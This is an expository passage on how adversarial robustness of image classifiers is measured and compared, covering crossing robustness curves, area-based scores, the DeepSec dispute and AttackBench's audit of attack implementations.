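In ℓ∞, AutoAttack wins on most defences at the usual ε but loses on most over the whole curve. This is partly because Scionis and colleagues chose the groups to do well on whole curves. They also drew straight lines between AutoAttack's ten measured points, which can make it look slightly weak and may explain some of the result. The difference is tiny, since 0.2 points is two images in a thousand. The methods differ more clearly in the number of queries they need. AutoAttack needed at most 6,691 queries per image on these defences in ℓ∞, but that covers only one value of ε.

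### Rankings of defences

Two robustness curves can cross any number of times. Suppose the smallest successful perturbations on three images are 1, 4 and 5 for model A, and 2, 3 and 6 for model B. At ε = 1, B is more robust, because the attack fools A on one image and B on none. At ε = 3, A is more robust, because the attack fools A on one image and B on two. At ε = 5, B is more robust again, because the attack fools A on all three images and B on two.

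Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, prove that for any two finite lists of perturbation sizes with no size in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that the first classifier makes fewer errors than the second at every size on one list and more errors at every size on the other.

The ranking of ordinary and adversarially trained networks very often changes with ε. Accuracy on clean images is robust accuracy at ε = 0, and adversarial training usually lowers it, so an ordinary network tends to lead at ε = 0 and be far behind at 8/255. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) suggests interpreting the trade-off between accuracy and robustness this way, with each model being the most robust at a different ε.

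The ranking of two defended models can change more than once as the perturbation grows. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), an early large study, tested 16 models with 15 attacks. Two of the models had been adversarially trained for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, one with PGD and one with the later TRADES method. The PGD-trained model was more accurate on clean images, at 87.3% against 84.9%. Under BIM at 8/255, the TRADES model was more accurate, at 56.8% against 48.3%. By ε = 0.15, the PGD-trained model was ahead again.

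The second of these crossings is easy to dismiss, because 0.15 is almost five times the budget that the models were trained for. But Dong and colleagues' figures contain another crossing, at sizes that people do use. One model had certified training, which minimises a provable bound on the worst loss. Another averaged its predictions over random noise. Under BIM, they compare as follows:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Median distance (ℓ∞) | Accuracy at 8/255 |
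|---|---|---|---|
| Certified training | 66.3% | 0.016 | 34.3% |
| Random noise | 86.1% | 0.018 | 23.5% |

The model with random noise has the larger median distance, but the one with certified training has the higher accuracy at 8/255. Their curves must therefore cross between 0.018 (about 4.6/255) and 8/255. Two papers would reach opposite conclusions about which defence was better if one reported only medians and the other reported only accuracy at 8/255.

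Risse and colleagues found a more complete reshuffle on CIFAR-10, using small networks and PGD in ℓ∞. The four defences were adversarial training, certified training, a method that pushes decision boundaries away from the training images (margin training, here combined with adversarial training), and a version of margin training for several norms at once. Their robust accuracies were:

| ε | Adversarial | Certified | Margin | Margin, several norms |
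|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. It is last by only one percentage point, but its drop relative to certified training is much larger, from 5 points ahead to 19 points behind.

Training for one ε may produce such crossings. On MNIST and a similar set of clothing pictures, Risse and colleagues saw the slope of the margin-trained models' curves change at about 0.1, the ε used in training. They suggest that training may have moved the boundary just past that distance from many images. If so, a test at 0.1 would show these models at their best.

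### The 2026 comparison of 30 defences

Those networks were small, so it was unclear whether the leading defences would change rank as easily. Scionis and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models, with 1,000 images each. They ran AutoAttack at ten values of ε and ranked the models at each. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places. In ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two.

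The rankings are more stable than these counts suggest. At the reference ℓ2 budget of 0.5, eight of the CIFAR-10 models had robust accuracies between 62.2% and 68.2% under the strongest group of attacks. If the other models' accuracies stayed the same, the model in 13th place would need only 4.1 more percentage points to reach eighth. Many moves of five places could therefore reflect quite small changes in robustness.

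Some of the reversals are large, though. Scionis and colleagues show two pairs of defences that change order only above the reference ε:

- In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, a model trained against ℓ∞ attacks had a robust accuracy of 70.3% at 0.5, and a model trained against three norms together had 58.9%. At larger budgets, the second model was ahead.
- In ℓ∞ on ImageNet, one model led another by 54.1% to 45.3% at 4/255 and fell behind it at larger budgets.

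They describe the second pair as the only such case they observed in ℓ∞. Their scores suggest that other kinds of crossings are more common. For example, the CIFAR-10 model ranked first at 8/255 had a smaller total area under its curve than the third-ranked model, so the third-ranked model must have been ahead at some other ε.

The ℓ∞ ranking on CIFAR-10, the one researchers use most, is fairly stable. If the models are ranked by area instead of by accuracy at 8/255, none of the 17 with any accuracy left at 8/255 moves by more than two places. The ℓ2 ranking changes much more. For example, a model trained against ℓ1 attacks ranks 14th by accuracy at 0.5 but third by area. This is probably because the models were trained differently. Many of the ℓ∞-trained models do well at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but at larger budgets they lose accuracy faster than models trained against ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks.

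### Ties at the top and bottom of the curve

A rank can also change for no substantive reason because of a floor effect. If ε is very large, every model's robust accuracy approaches zero, and the ranking then depends on tiny differences between near-equal scores. In ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, three of the models that Scionis and colleagues tested had an accuracy of 0.0% at 8/255. A test at 8/255 can't separate these models, even though they weren't equally fragile. The average distance for the best of the three was about ten times that for the worst.

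Near-ties are more misleading than exact ties because readers can mistake them for real differences. In ℓ2 on ImageNet, at the reference budget of 3.0, one model had a robust accuracy of 2.1% and another 1.6%. Chance could easily explain this difference of five images. Over all sizes, the second model looks better, with an average distance about 14% larger.

Attacks also become hard to rank when ε is large. Zheng and colleagues tested attacks that use the target model's output probabilities but not its gradients. At an ε of 1/255, none succeeded on more than 31% of images. At 32/255, one of them (NES) reached 79% and all the others reached 100%, so a table at that budget would show only that NES is weaker than the rest. For defences, accuracy under attack is limited by clean accuracy. At a very small ε, attacks change the predicted label of almost no images, so the ranking mostly reflects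 clean accuracy.

A researcher can tell a real reversal from a tie by counting the images on which two defences, A and B, disagree. Suppose that at 4/255, A withstands the attack on 40 images where B fails, and B withstands it on 12 where A fails. If the counts at 12/255 are 10 and 38, the order has changed, because chance would seldom produce such uneven splits in opposite directions. If they are 3 and 5, both models' accuracy under attack has fallen close to zero. In that case, more test images would help to separate the defences, but a smaller ε usually helps more.

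### The area under the curve

When curves cross, a natural way to get a single ranking is to compare the areas beneath them. If ρ(ε) is robust accuracy and E is the largest size included, the area is

$$\int_0^{E}\rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon \;=\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\min(d_x,\,E)$$

where dₓ is again the smallest successful perturbation for image x. The two sides are equal because each image holds the curve up until ε reaches dₓ. The area is therefore the average distance, with any distance above E counted as E. Images that the model gets wrong from the start add nothing, so a model's area also depends on its clean accuracy.

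A larger area means a more robust model or, when attacks are compared on the same model, a less effective attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) therefore treats the attack with the smallest area as the most effective.

Wu and colleagues built a toolkit that compares attacks by the area under a curve of success rate against perturbation size, so a larger area is better. The user picks a range of sizes, divides it into equal parts, tries many settings of each attack and keeps the best result in each part. The toolkit then joins these points with straight lines or fits a smooth curve, and computes the area underneath. When Wu and colleagues fitted polynomials of order three or four, the curves went above 100% and below 0%, so they settled on order five.

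For defences, Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). They first build an imaginary best defence, called the defence frontier, by taking for each image the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves. A model's DOI is its own area divided by the frontier's:

$$\mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{\int_0^{E}\rho_f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^{E}\rho_{\text{frontier}}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}=\frac{\sum_x d_f(x)}{\sum_x \max_g d_g(x)}$$

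Here E is the size at which the frontier's accuracy reaches zero, and g runs over all the models. No model's distance on any image can exceed E, so the cut-off never applies, and the DOI reduces to a ratio of two average distances. The denominator is the same for every model, so within one pool and one norm, the DOI ranks models exactly as their average distances do. Adding a new model to the pool may lower the others' scores but can't change their order.

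The amount of computation also has fairly little effect on the scores. Across two datasets and four norms, six of the eight rankings were the same with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image.

### What an area leaves to choice

The DOI needs no reference ε, but it doesn't remove the choice of which sizes matter. Take two models and three images, with distances in units of 1/255:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average | DOI |
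|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 4 | 12 | 6 | 0.82 |
| Model B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.68 |
| Frontier | 5 | 5 | 12 | 7.33 | 1 |

Model A wins on the DOI, but at ε = 4 the attack fools A on two of the three images and B on none. A's advantage comes entirely from image 3, at sizes between 5 and 12. If the range ends at 8/255, A's area falls to 4.67 while B's remains 5, so B wins. The two areas are equal when the range ends at 9/255, so the winner depends on the endpoint chosen for the comparison.

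An area also gives equal weight to equal stretches of ε. The stretch from 8/255 to 16/255 counts eight times as much as the stretch from 1/255 to 2/255, though both double the perturbation. A more general score makes the weights explicit:

$$\int_0^{\infty} w(\varepsilon)\,\rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

An ordinary area under the curve uses a constant weight w up to E and zero beyond it. A test at 8/255 puts all the weight on that budget. If w gives the probability that an attacker has each budget, the score is the probability that the model correctly classifies a random image perturbed by that attacker. That would be the right score for a deployed system, but nobody has good estimates of those probabilities for image classifiers.

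The distance between classes can at least show where the range of perturbation sizes should end. On a sample of CIFAR-10, Risse and colleagues found that the closest two images with different labels were 0.27 apart in ℓ∞. Perturbations of half that size, 0.135, can turn both images into the picture midway between them, and no classifier can give that picture both labels. For a set of German traffic signs, the smallest distance was only 0.07, so the same problem arises at about 9/255. A range that suits one dataset may therefore be far too long for another.

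Research on certified defences suggests that averages of this kind can mislead. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. It uses the share of copies that agree to calculate a certified radius, a distance within which no perturbation can change the answer. Researchers often rank such defences by their average certified radius, which is the area under the curve of certified accuracy.

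According to Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, this average rewards progress on easy images far more than on hard ones. With a noise level of 1, raising the share of agreeing copies from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.7 to an image's radius. Raising the share of correct copies from zero to 76% adds no more than that. The average can even favour a useless classifier. On a balanced two-class problem, Sun and colleagues compared a classifier that always gives the same answer with one that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. The results depended on the number of copies:

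| Noisy copies per image | Always the same answer | Right on 90% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier stays ahead, although it gets half the images wrong.

Distances found by attacks don't follow the formula for certified radii, so the bias may be less severe for the DOI. But with an average distance, a few very robust images can still make up for many fragile ones. The constant classifier would also break the index. If it always outputs "cat", no attack can make it misclassify a cat, so the frontier never reaches zero and the range has no end.

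Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area under the curve doesn't show whether a model is robust to small perturbations or to large ones. They advise choosing between two defences partly by which perturbation sizes matter for the intended use.

### The case for keeping one ε

Researchers who report a single ε can reply that their claim concerns only that ε, so a collapse at a larger one doesn't refute it. Dong and colleagues accept this about their own benchmark. They tested defences under conditions that the original papers' claims didn't cover, and wrote that they didn't mean to contradict those papers' results.

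The reply is also sound when the limit comes from a real requirement. An attacker who can make changes of up to 8/255 can also make any smaller change, so robust accuracy at 8/255 covers everything that attacker can do. A model that is more robust at 4/255 but less robust at 8/255 would be the wrong choice against that attacker. There is also a practical argument for using a single budget. Croce and colleagues wanted RobustBench to be as accurate as possible with a reasonable amount of computation, and running AutoAttack once per model takes much less than running it ten times.

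The reply is weaker when the value of ε is only a convention. If 7/255 or 9/255 would have worked as well, a ranking that holds only at 8/255 isn't very useful. Dai and colleagues make the related point that a defence trained for an ℓ2 budget of 0.50 should not do drastically worse at 0.51, and they treat this kind of stability as a separate goal.

The reply also doesn't justify calling a method "more robust" or "stronger" without naming a size. That is a claim about the curve, and few papers have the evidence for it. Risse and colleagues found that, of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results at only one ε and five examined a wide range. Testing at half and twice the usual ε as well would take only two more runs per model. On Risse and colleagues' small CIFAR-10 networks, adding a test at 4/255 to the usual one at 8/255 would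 have shown certified training in first place at both sizes, with only the last two defences changing places.

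## Is a weak result due to the attack or to how it was run?

A comparison of two attacks can be unfair even if both use the same norm, ε and test images, because one may have had more computation, better settings or a correct implementation. The table reports both results under the attacks' names, so a reader can't tell whether a weak result is due to the attack or to how it was run. In one well-known comparison from 2019, such differences halved an attack's success rate.

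### The DeepSec dispute

Ling and colleagues presented DeepSec, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, at the 2019 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They rewrote its 16 attacks and 13 defences to fit one interface. They ran the attacks on an undefended model, kept the images that fooled it, tested the defended models on those images, and averaged the results.

Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, examined four of DeepSec's attacks and one of its defences, and found a significant flaw in each. FGSM is the clearest example. DeepSec reported that it fooled an MNIST model on 30.4% of images at ε = 0.3, but Carlini's implementation fooled the same model on 66% at the same ε. FGSM has no step count or step size to get wrong, so the gap almost certainly came from an error in the code.

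An unfinished draft of the critique describes a careful way to check this. Carlini copied DeepSec's trained weights into a second software framework and confirmed that the two models agreed on every training and test image. Carlini then attacked the copy with CleverHans, an established attack library, and ran the resulting images on the original model. The success rate was the same on both, so copying the weights had not caused the difference.

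Other attacks in DeepSec also did worse than they should have. JSMA, which changes a limited number of pixels, succeeded on 76% of images in DeepSec and on 95% with the official code in CleverHans. DeepSec reported success rates of 75.6% for BIM and 82.4% for PGD at ε = 0.3, while earlier work had reported 100%.

DeepSec reported each success rate without any measure of spread. When Carlini ran DeepSec's FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. The published 30.4% was therefore an ordinary result for that code. Because 66% was almost five standard deviations above the average, bad luck can't explain the gap between 30.4% and 66%.

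The spread is suspicious because FGSM has no random step, so repeated runs on the same model and images should give identical results. Even if each run had drawn a new sample of 1,000 images, chance would have produced a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points, so something else in the code or set-up must have varied.

With a spread of 6.8 points, two runs of the same attack would often differ by ten points, so single runs are nearly useless for ranking attacks. A researcher would need about 30 runs of each attack to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of five points between two attacks that varied this much. BIM and PGD were 6.8 points apart in DeepSec, and that gap could easily be chance if they varied as much as FGSM did.

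An attack can look weaker than another because the two were tested on different images. In DeepSec's table of defences, a one-step attack called LLC looks stronger than its iterative version, ILLC. Both aim for the class that the model considers least likely. Against a model trained with PGD, LLC succeeded 39% of the time and ILLC 16.3%. But DeepSec tested defences only on images that had already fooled the undefended model. LLC had produced 134 of these from 1,000 attempts, while ILLC had produced 1,000.

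LLC fooled the defended model with about 52 images and ILLC with 163. The other 866 LLC images were not tested on the defended model, but they had failed against an undefended one, so they seem unlikely to have succeeded often. The percentages ranked the attacks in the opposite order because they had different denominators.

**Averages over attacks and norms.** DeepSec's average weighted ℓ∞ attacks at 50%, ℓ2 attacks at 45% and ℓ0 attacks at 5%. Carlini points out that no attacker would choose a norm and then an attack at random. The weights seem to come from how many attacks of each kind the platform happened to include. Suppose a defence keeps 80% accuracy under every ℓ∞ attack and 20% under every other attack. Its average is 50% if half the attacks use ℓ∞ and 40% if a third do, although the defence hasn't changed.

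DeepSec tested detectors, which try to flag adversarial images. On MNIST, attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.6 got past the detectors less often than attacks with a limit of 0.2. Carlini objected that an attacker with more power should never do worse. The draft traces the anomaly to the use of FGSM, which takes one step of the full size. FGSM is therefore a poor stand-in for an attacker who can choose how much of the budget to use, and the anomaly needn't be a coding error.

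Carlini examined PGD adversarial training, a defence that DeepSec had also run badly. DeepSec used a smaller network and a different loss from the original method, and trained for 20 passes through the data instead of 83. It then concluded that a weaker form of adversarial training worked better, which contradicted earlier results.

### The reply from DeepSec

Carlini also raised the objections on DeepSec's public code page. In one discussion there, *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), the owner of the code replied that the paper had openly assumed an attacker who knows the original model but is unaware of any defence. The owner added that an attack adapted to each defence depends heavily on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given adaptation is the best.

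That last point is true, but it doesn't justify the design. A researcher can run ordinary PGD directly on a defended model without adapting the attack, and the owner said that DeepSec's code could do this for most defences if the user swapped the model file. Replaying images made for a different model measures how well attacks transfer, which is a much easier test for a defence to pass. Carlini accepted that transfer is worth studying but wanted the paper's abstract and conclusions to state that it had measured transfer. A speaker at another conference had already quoted the paper as evidence that defences work against attackers with full access.

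The reply addressed the choice of attacker but not the FGSM result. DeepSec's FGSM and JSMA figures were also too low for the undefended models, so even a reader who accepts all of its assumptions would have to discount its comparison of attacks.

### A common test for 102 implementations

AttackBench, which Cinà and colleagues published in its final form at the AAAI conference in 2025, tests both the attacks and the code that people use to run them. It covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six public libraries and from the attacks' original authors. The targets were five CIFAR-10 models, with the whole test set, and four ImageNet models, with 5,000 images. (The paper gives a total of 815 experiments, but the 510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet that it lists add up to 650.)

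Every implementation ran with its default settings, apart from some changes to C&W, and could use at most 2,000 queries per image. A wrapper around the model counts forward and backward passes without changing the attack's code. Cinà and colleagues explain in the preprint's appendix that once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero. The attack can then finish without crashing, but it makes no further progress.

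AttackBench's wrapper also saves the best adversarial image found so far. Many libraries return the last image instead, which may be worse. AttackBench can therefore report a better result for an attack than a user would get by running the same library directly.

To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues compare its robustness curve with that of an imaginary best attack, which has the smallest distance that any tested attack found for each image. Let ρ(0) be the model's clean accuracy, and let ε₀ be the size at which the best attack brings accuracy down to zero. The optimality of attack a on one model is

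$$\mathrm{LO}(a)=\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-\int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-\int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_*(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}$$

where ρₐ is the curve for attack a and ρ\* is the curve for the best attack. An attack's overall score is its average over the models. A score of 100% means that it matched the best known distance on every image.

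The formula is easier to interpret in terms of distances. If dₐ is the distance that attack a found for an image and d\* is the smallest known, the score is the same as

$$\mathrm{LO}(a)=\frac{\sum_x \big(\varepsilon_0-\min(d_a(x),\,\varepsilon_0)\big)}{\sum_x \big(\varepsilon_0-d_*(x)\big)}$$

with both sums taken over the images that the model originally gets right. An attack earns credit for how far its perturbation falls below ε₀, and ε₀ is the distance of the hardest image.

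In the earlier example of five invented images, PGD needs perturbations of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 (in units of 1/255) and FGSM needs 1, 4, 6, 12 and 20. If these are the only two attacks, PGD is the best attack and ε₀ is 9. PGD's credits are 8, 7, 6, 4 and 0, a total of 25. FGSM's are 8, 5, 3, 0 and 0, a total of 16, so it scores 64%. If the fifth image were much harder, so that PGD needed 40 and FGSM needed 50, FGSM's score would rise to 92%, even though its results on the other four images would be the same.

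One very robust image can make every attack look good. The score is useful for ranking attacks on the same model, but a score of 90 on one model and 70 on another doesn't show that the attack worked better on the first.

### The scores, and what lies behind them

These are some of the published ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10. The success rate has no limit on ε, and the last column counts forward and backward passes together:

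| Attack and code | Success rate | Optimality | Queries used per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, original | 100% | 97.5 | 1,530 |
| PGD, AdvLib | 100% | 93.2 | 1,990 |
| APGD, ART | 94.5% | 77.5 | 1,541 |
| FGSM, five libraries | 97.6% | 62.9 | 60 |
| C&W, ART | 86.2% | 62.5 | 1,961 |

APGD did best even though it is a fixed-budget attack and had to split its queries among the runs of a search over ε. C&W surprisingly looks no better than FGSM, but this result is for its ℓ∞ version, in one library's code, with a much shorter search than its inventors used. The better-known ℓ2 version of C&W did far better in some libraries and poorly in others.

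The preprint's appendix gives results for each library and model. On two CIFAR-10 models, every ℓ2 version of C&W succeeded on at least 99% of images, so the scores mostly reflect the size of the perturbations:

| Library | Undefended model: optimality | Queries | Adversarially trained model: optimality | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 95.5 | 2,000 | 95.2 | 2,000 |
| ART | 84.8 | 1,999 | 88.6 | 1,999 |
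| AdvLib | 96.0 | 1,998 | 81.3 | 1,998 |
| Foolbox | 95.8 | 1,560 | 77.0 | 1,232 |
| TorchAttacks | 65.3 | 402 | 44.8 | 460 |

The TorchAttacks version stopped after about a fifth of the permitted queries, which probably explains most of its deficit. CleverHans, ART and AdvLib all used about 2,000 queries on the trained model, but their scores differ by up to 14 points, which the amount of computation can't explain. A paper that reports beating C&W on that model may have beaten a version that scores 95 or one that scores 45.

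FGSM's ℓ∞ score on the same trained model, by contrast, was 62.1 in all five libraries. Programmers have very few choices to make when implementing a one-step method, which makes DeepSec's failure to reproduce FGSM more striking.

Some of the differences have known causes. In ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD scored 90.9 and ART's version 25.6. Cinà and colleagues found that ART starts the attack from five random points by default, whereas the original starts from one. More starts normally help at a fixed ε, but when the attack searches over ε under a query cap, they use up queries it needs to try smaller values. If the cap is 2,000 queries and each start takes 200, the attack can try ten values of ε with one start but only two with five.

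Some versions of C&W and FAB compute the gradients of two logits separately and then subtract them. Computing the gradient of the difference gives the same answer with one backward pass instead of two. On the undefended model, ART's ℓ2 C&W made about three backward passes for every forward pass, so it completed fewer steps than a version that made one of each.

Another large gap appeared on ImageNet, where AdvLib's APGD scored 97 in ℓ∞ and the original code scored 39.1. Cinà and colleagues note that the original code used the cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib used the DLR loss. This difference probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because the two versions did about equally well in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, where their losses presumably differed in the same way.

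AttackBench also found bugs. For example, TorchAttacks' version of DeepFool could crash on certain labels, and Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN could crash during its projection step. Crashes are less dangerous than bugs that let the code finish, because a crashed run produces no success rate to publish.

On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, the TorchAttacks version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes in ℓ2, and its success rate was 5.2%. The model gets about that share of images wrong with no attack, so the attack seems to have done nothing. By the benchmark's formula it should have scored close to zero, but the appendix gives it 66.2. The scoring code may treat missing results differently from the formula. Until someone explains the discrepancy, scores for attacks with low success rates are hard to trust, and the ℓ∞ figure for C&W may be affected too.

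### Is an equal query cap fair?

A query cap stops an attack from winning only because it ran for longer. It also covers work that a step limit would miss, such as restarts or an inner search for settings. But attacks use queries so differently that the same cap restricts some severely and others not at all.

AttackBench's query cap disadvantages C&W the most. Carlini and Wagner's tuning runs used about 400,000 queries per image. AttackBench allows 0.5% of that, and Cinà and colleagues had to change C&W's settings to fit the whole search for the constant c within the cap. They argue that 1,000 steps are enough for attacks to converge. This is reasonable for a single run, but C&W has to divide its 1,000 steps among several values of c, so a search over five values would leave 200 steps for each.

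The query cap matters more in some cases than in others. On the undefended model, three libraries' ℓ2 versions of C&W scored between 95.5 and 96.0 under the cap, while the best attack of any kind scored 98.9, so a longer search couldn't have improved them by much. The ℓ∞ version is slower because it also has to keep lowering its threshold τ, and its score of 62.5 may be due more to the cap than to the method. A second run with 20,000 queries, ten times as many, would settle this.

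FGSM, by contrast, used only 60 of its 2,000 queries, because it stops after trying one step at each value of ε. An experimenter could use the rest for random starts, but that would be a different attack. The cap therefore sets the same maximum for FGSM and PGD but doesn't equalise their computation.

Whether that is unfair to FGSM depends on what the comparison is for. If a researcher wants the strongest evidence against a defence, FGSM's speed doesn't make up for missing errors that PGD finds. If the attack has to run millions of times, as in adversarial training, computation matters a great deal, and PGD should also be limited to 60 queries when compared with FGSM. Splitting those queries over ten values of ε would leave PGD three steps at each. AttackBench has no such test, so it can't show which attack is better when computation is scarce.

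To avoid choosing a cap, one can record the best distance after 20, 60, 200, 600 and 2,000 queries and plot the results. FMN would probably do well at low query counts, since in ℓ∞ it usually comes close to its final distance within a few dozen queries. C&W would do badly at first and improve with more queries. The wrapper already tracks the number of queries and the best result so far, so most of the code needed for this exists.

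Query counts are also an imperfect measure of how much computation an attack uses. AttackBench counts forward and backward passes equally, although a backward pass usually takes longer, and it leaves out the attack's own calculations. In the ℓ∞ test on CIFAR-10, AdvLib's PGD used 30% more queries than the original APGD code but took 282 seconds, compared with 712 for APGD. Query counts are still better for comparing methods because they don't depend on the hardware or on how efficient the code is, but running time may matter more to someone choosing which library to install.

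### Settings and tuning

AttackBench uses default settings, so nobody can favour an attack by tuning it, and the results show what most users will get. But defaults vary in quality, and developers chose them for different purposes. ART's five random starts make sense for testing a model at one ε. The resulting score of 25.6 is a fair measure of how that default performs in a search under a cap, but not of APGD itself.

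Papers that introduce an attack usually have the reverse problem. Researchers know their own method well and try many settings for it, but run the older attacks with the library's default settings, so part of the reported improvement may come from tuning. Dang and colleagues ran C&W for only ten iterations, an extreme example of a setting that no one would choose after looking at the alternatives.

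The remedy is to give every attack the same tuning effort and to count the queries that tuning uses. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings of an attack, each with 2,000 queries per image. If the researcher tries them all on every test image and keeps the smallest distance, the attack has used 40,000 queries per image, and a rival that ran once should get the same number. If the researcher instead tries the settings on 20 separate images and picks one to use on the test set, the tuning takes 800,000 queries, which is only 800 extra per image over 1,000 test images.

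Readers also need to know which settings the researcher actually used. Carlini's draft lists several places where DeepSec's paper and code differed. For R+FGSM, a variant of FGSM that adds a random step, the paper gave ε = 0.05 on CIFAR-10, while the instructions supplied with the code gave 0.1. The code also ran C&W's search for c for five rounds instead of the original ten, which the paper didn't mention. The draft notes that this change often has little effect. The difference in ε is more serious, because a reader who trusted the paper would think the attack had half the budget that the instructions called for.

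### Checks that can expose a bad run

Since an ideal attack's behaviour is partly predictable, a researcher can often detect a bad run without knowing the right answer.

**More steps should not lower an attack's success rate.** If an attack fools fewer images after 200 steps than after 100, it is probably returning its last attempt instead of its best. Saving the best result, as AttackBench does, fixes this. Random starts can also cause small drops by chance, so both runs should begin from the same point.

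**An iterative attack should do at least as well as its one-step version.** In DeepSec's table, the one-step LLC attack appeared to beat its iterative version, ILLC. The cause was the choice of images, not the attack code, so it makes sense to check which images each success rate is computed over before searching for a bug.

**A larger ε should not make an attack less successful** if the attack searches the whole ball. FGSM can do worse at a larger ε even when it is implemented correctly, as probably happened in DeepSec's detector tests. The same result from PGD would deserve investigation.

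**With no limit on ε, an attack should reach 100%.** AttackBench reports this figure for every implementation. It immediately exposes the TorchAttacks APGD that fooled the undefended model on only 5.2% of images, and it casts doubt on ART's ℓ∞ C&W at 86.2%. (FGSM's 97.6% is again a limitation of the method.)

But an attack can pass this last check and still be nearly useless. On the adversarially trained model, AdvLib's ℓ∞ version of C&W succeeded on every image, but its optimality was only 0.6 because its perturbations were far larger than necessary. ART's version succeeded on 99.7% of the same images and had an optimality of 61.7. Only comparing the perturbation sizes with those from another attack, or from another library's version of the same attack, could have revealed the problem.

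These checks take little effort, but researchers still miss problems that they would reveal. Sabre, a defence accepted at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, appeared to resist attack. According to Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, the Sabre paper's figures contained all the evidence needed to see that its evaluation was wrong. They showed signs of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients give an attack no useful direction even though adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget.

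Attacks on the Sabre defence gave weak results because of a bug in the evaluation code. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) changed one line of that code, and Sabre's robust accuracy fell to 0%. Sabre's developers then added a new component to the defence, but it also had a bug. Carlini changed one more line, and robust accuracy fell below the baseline.
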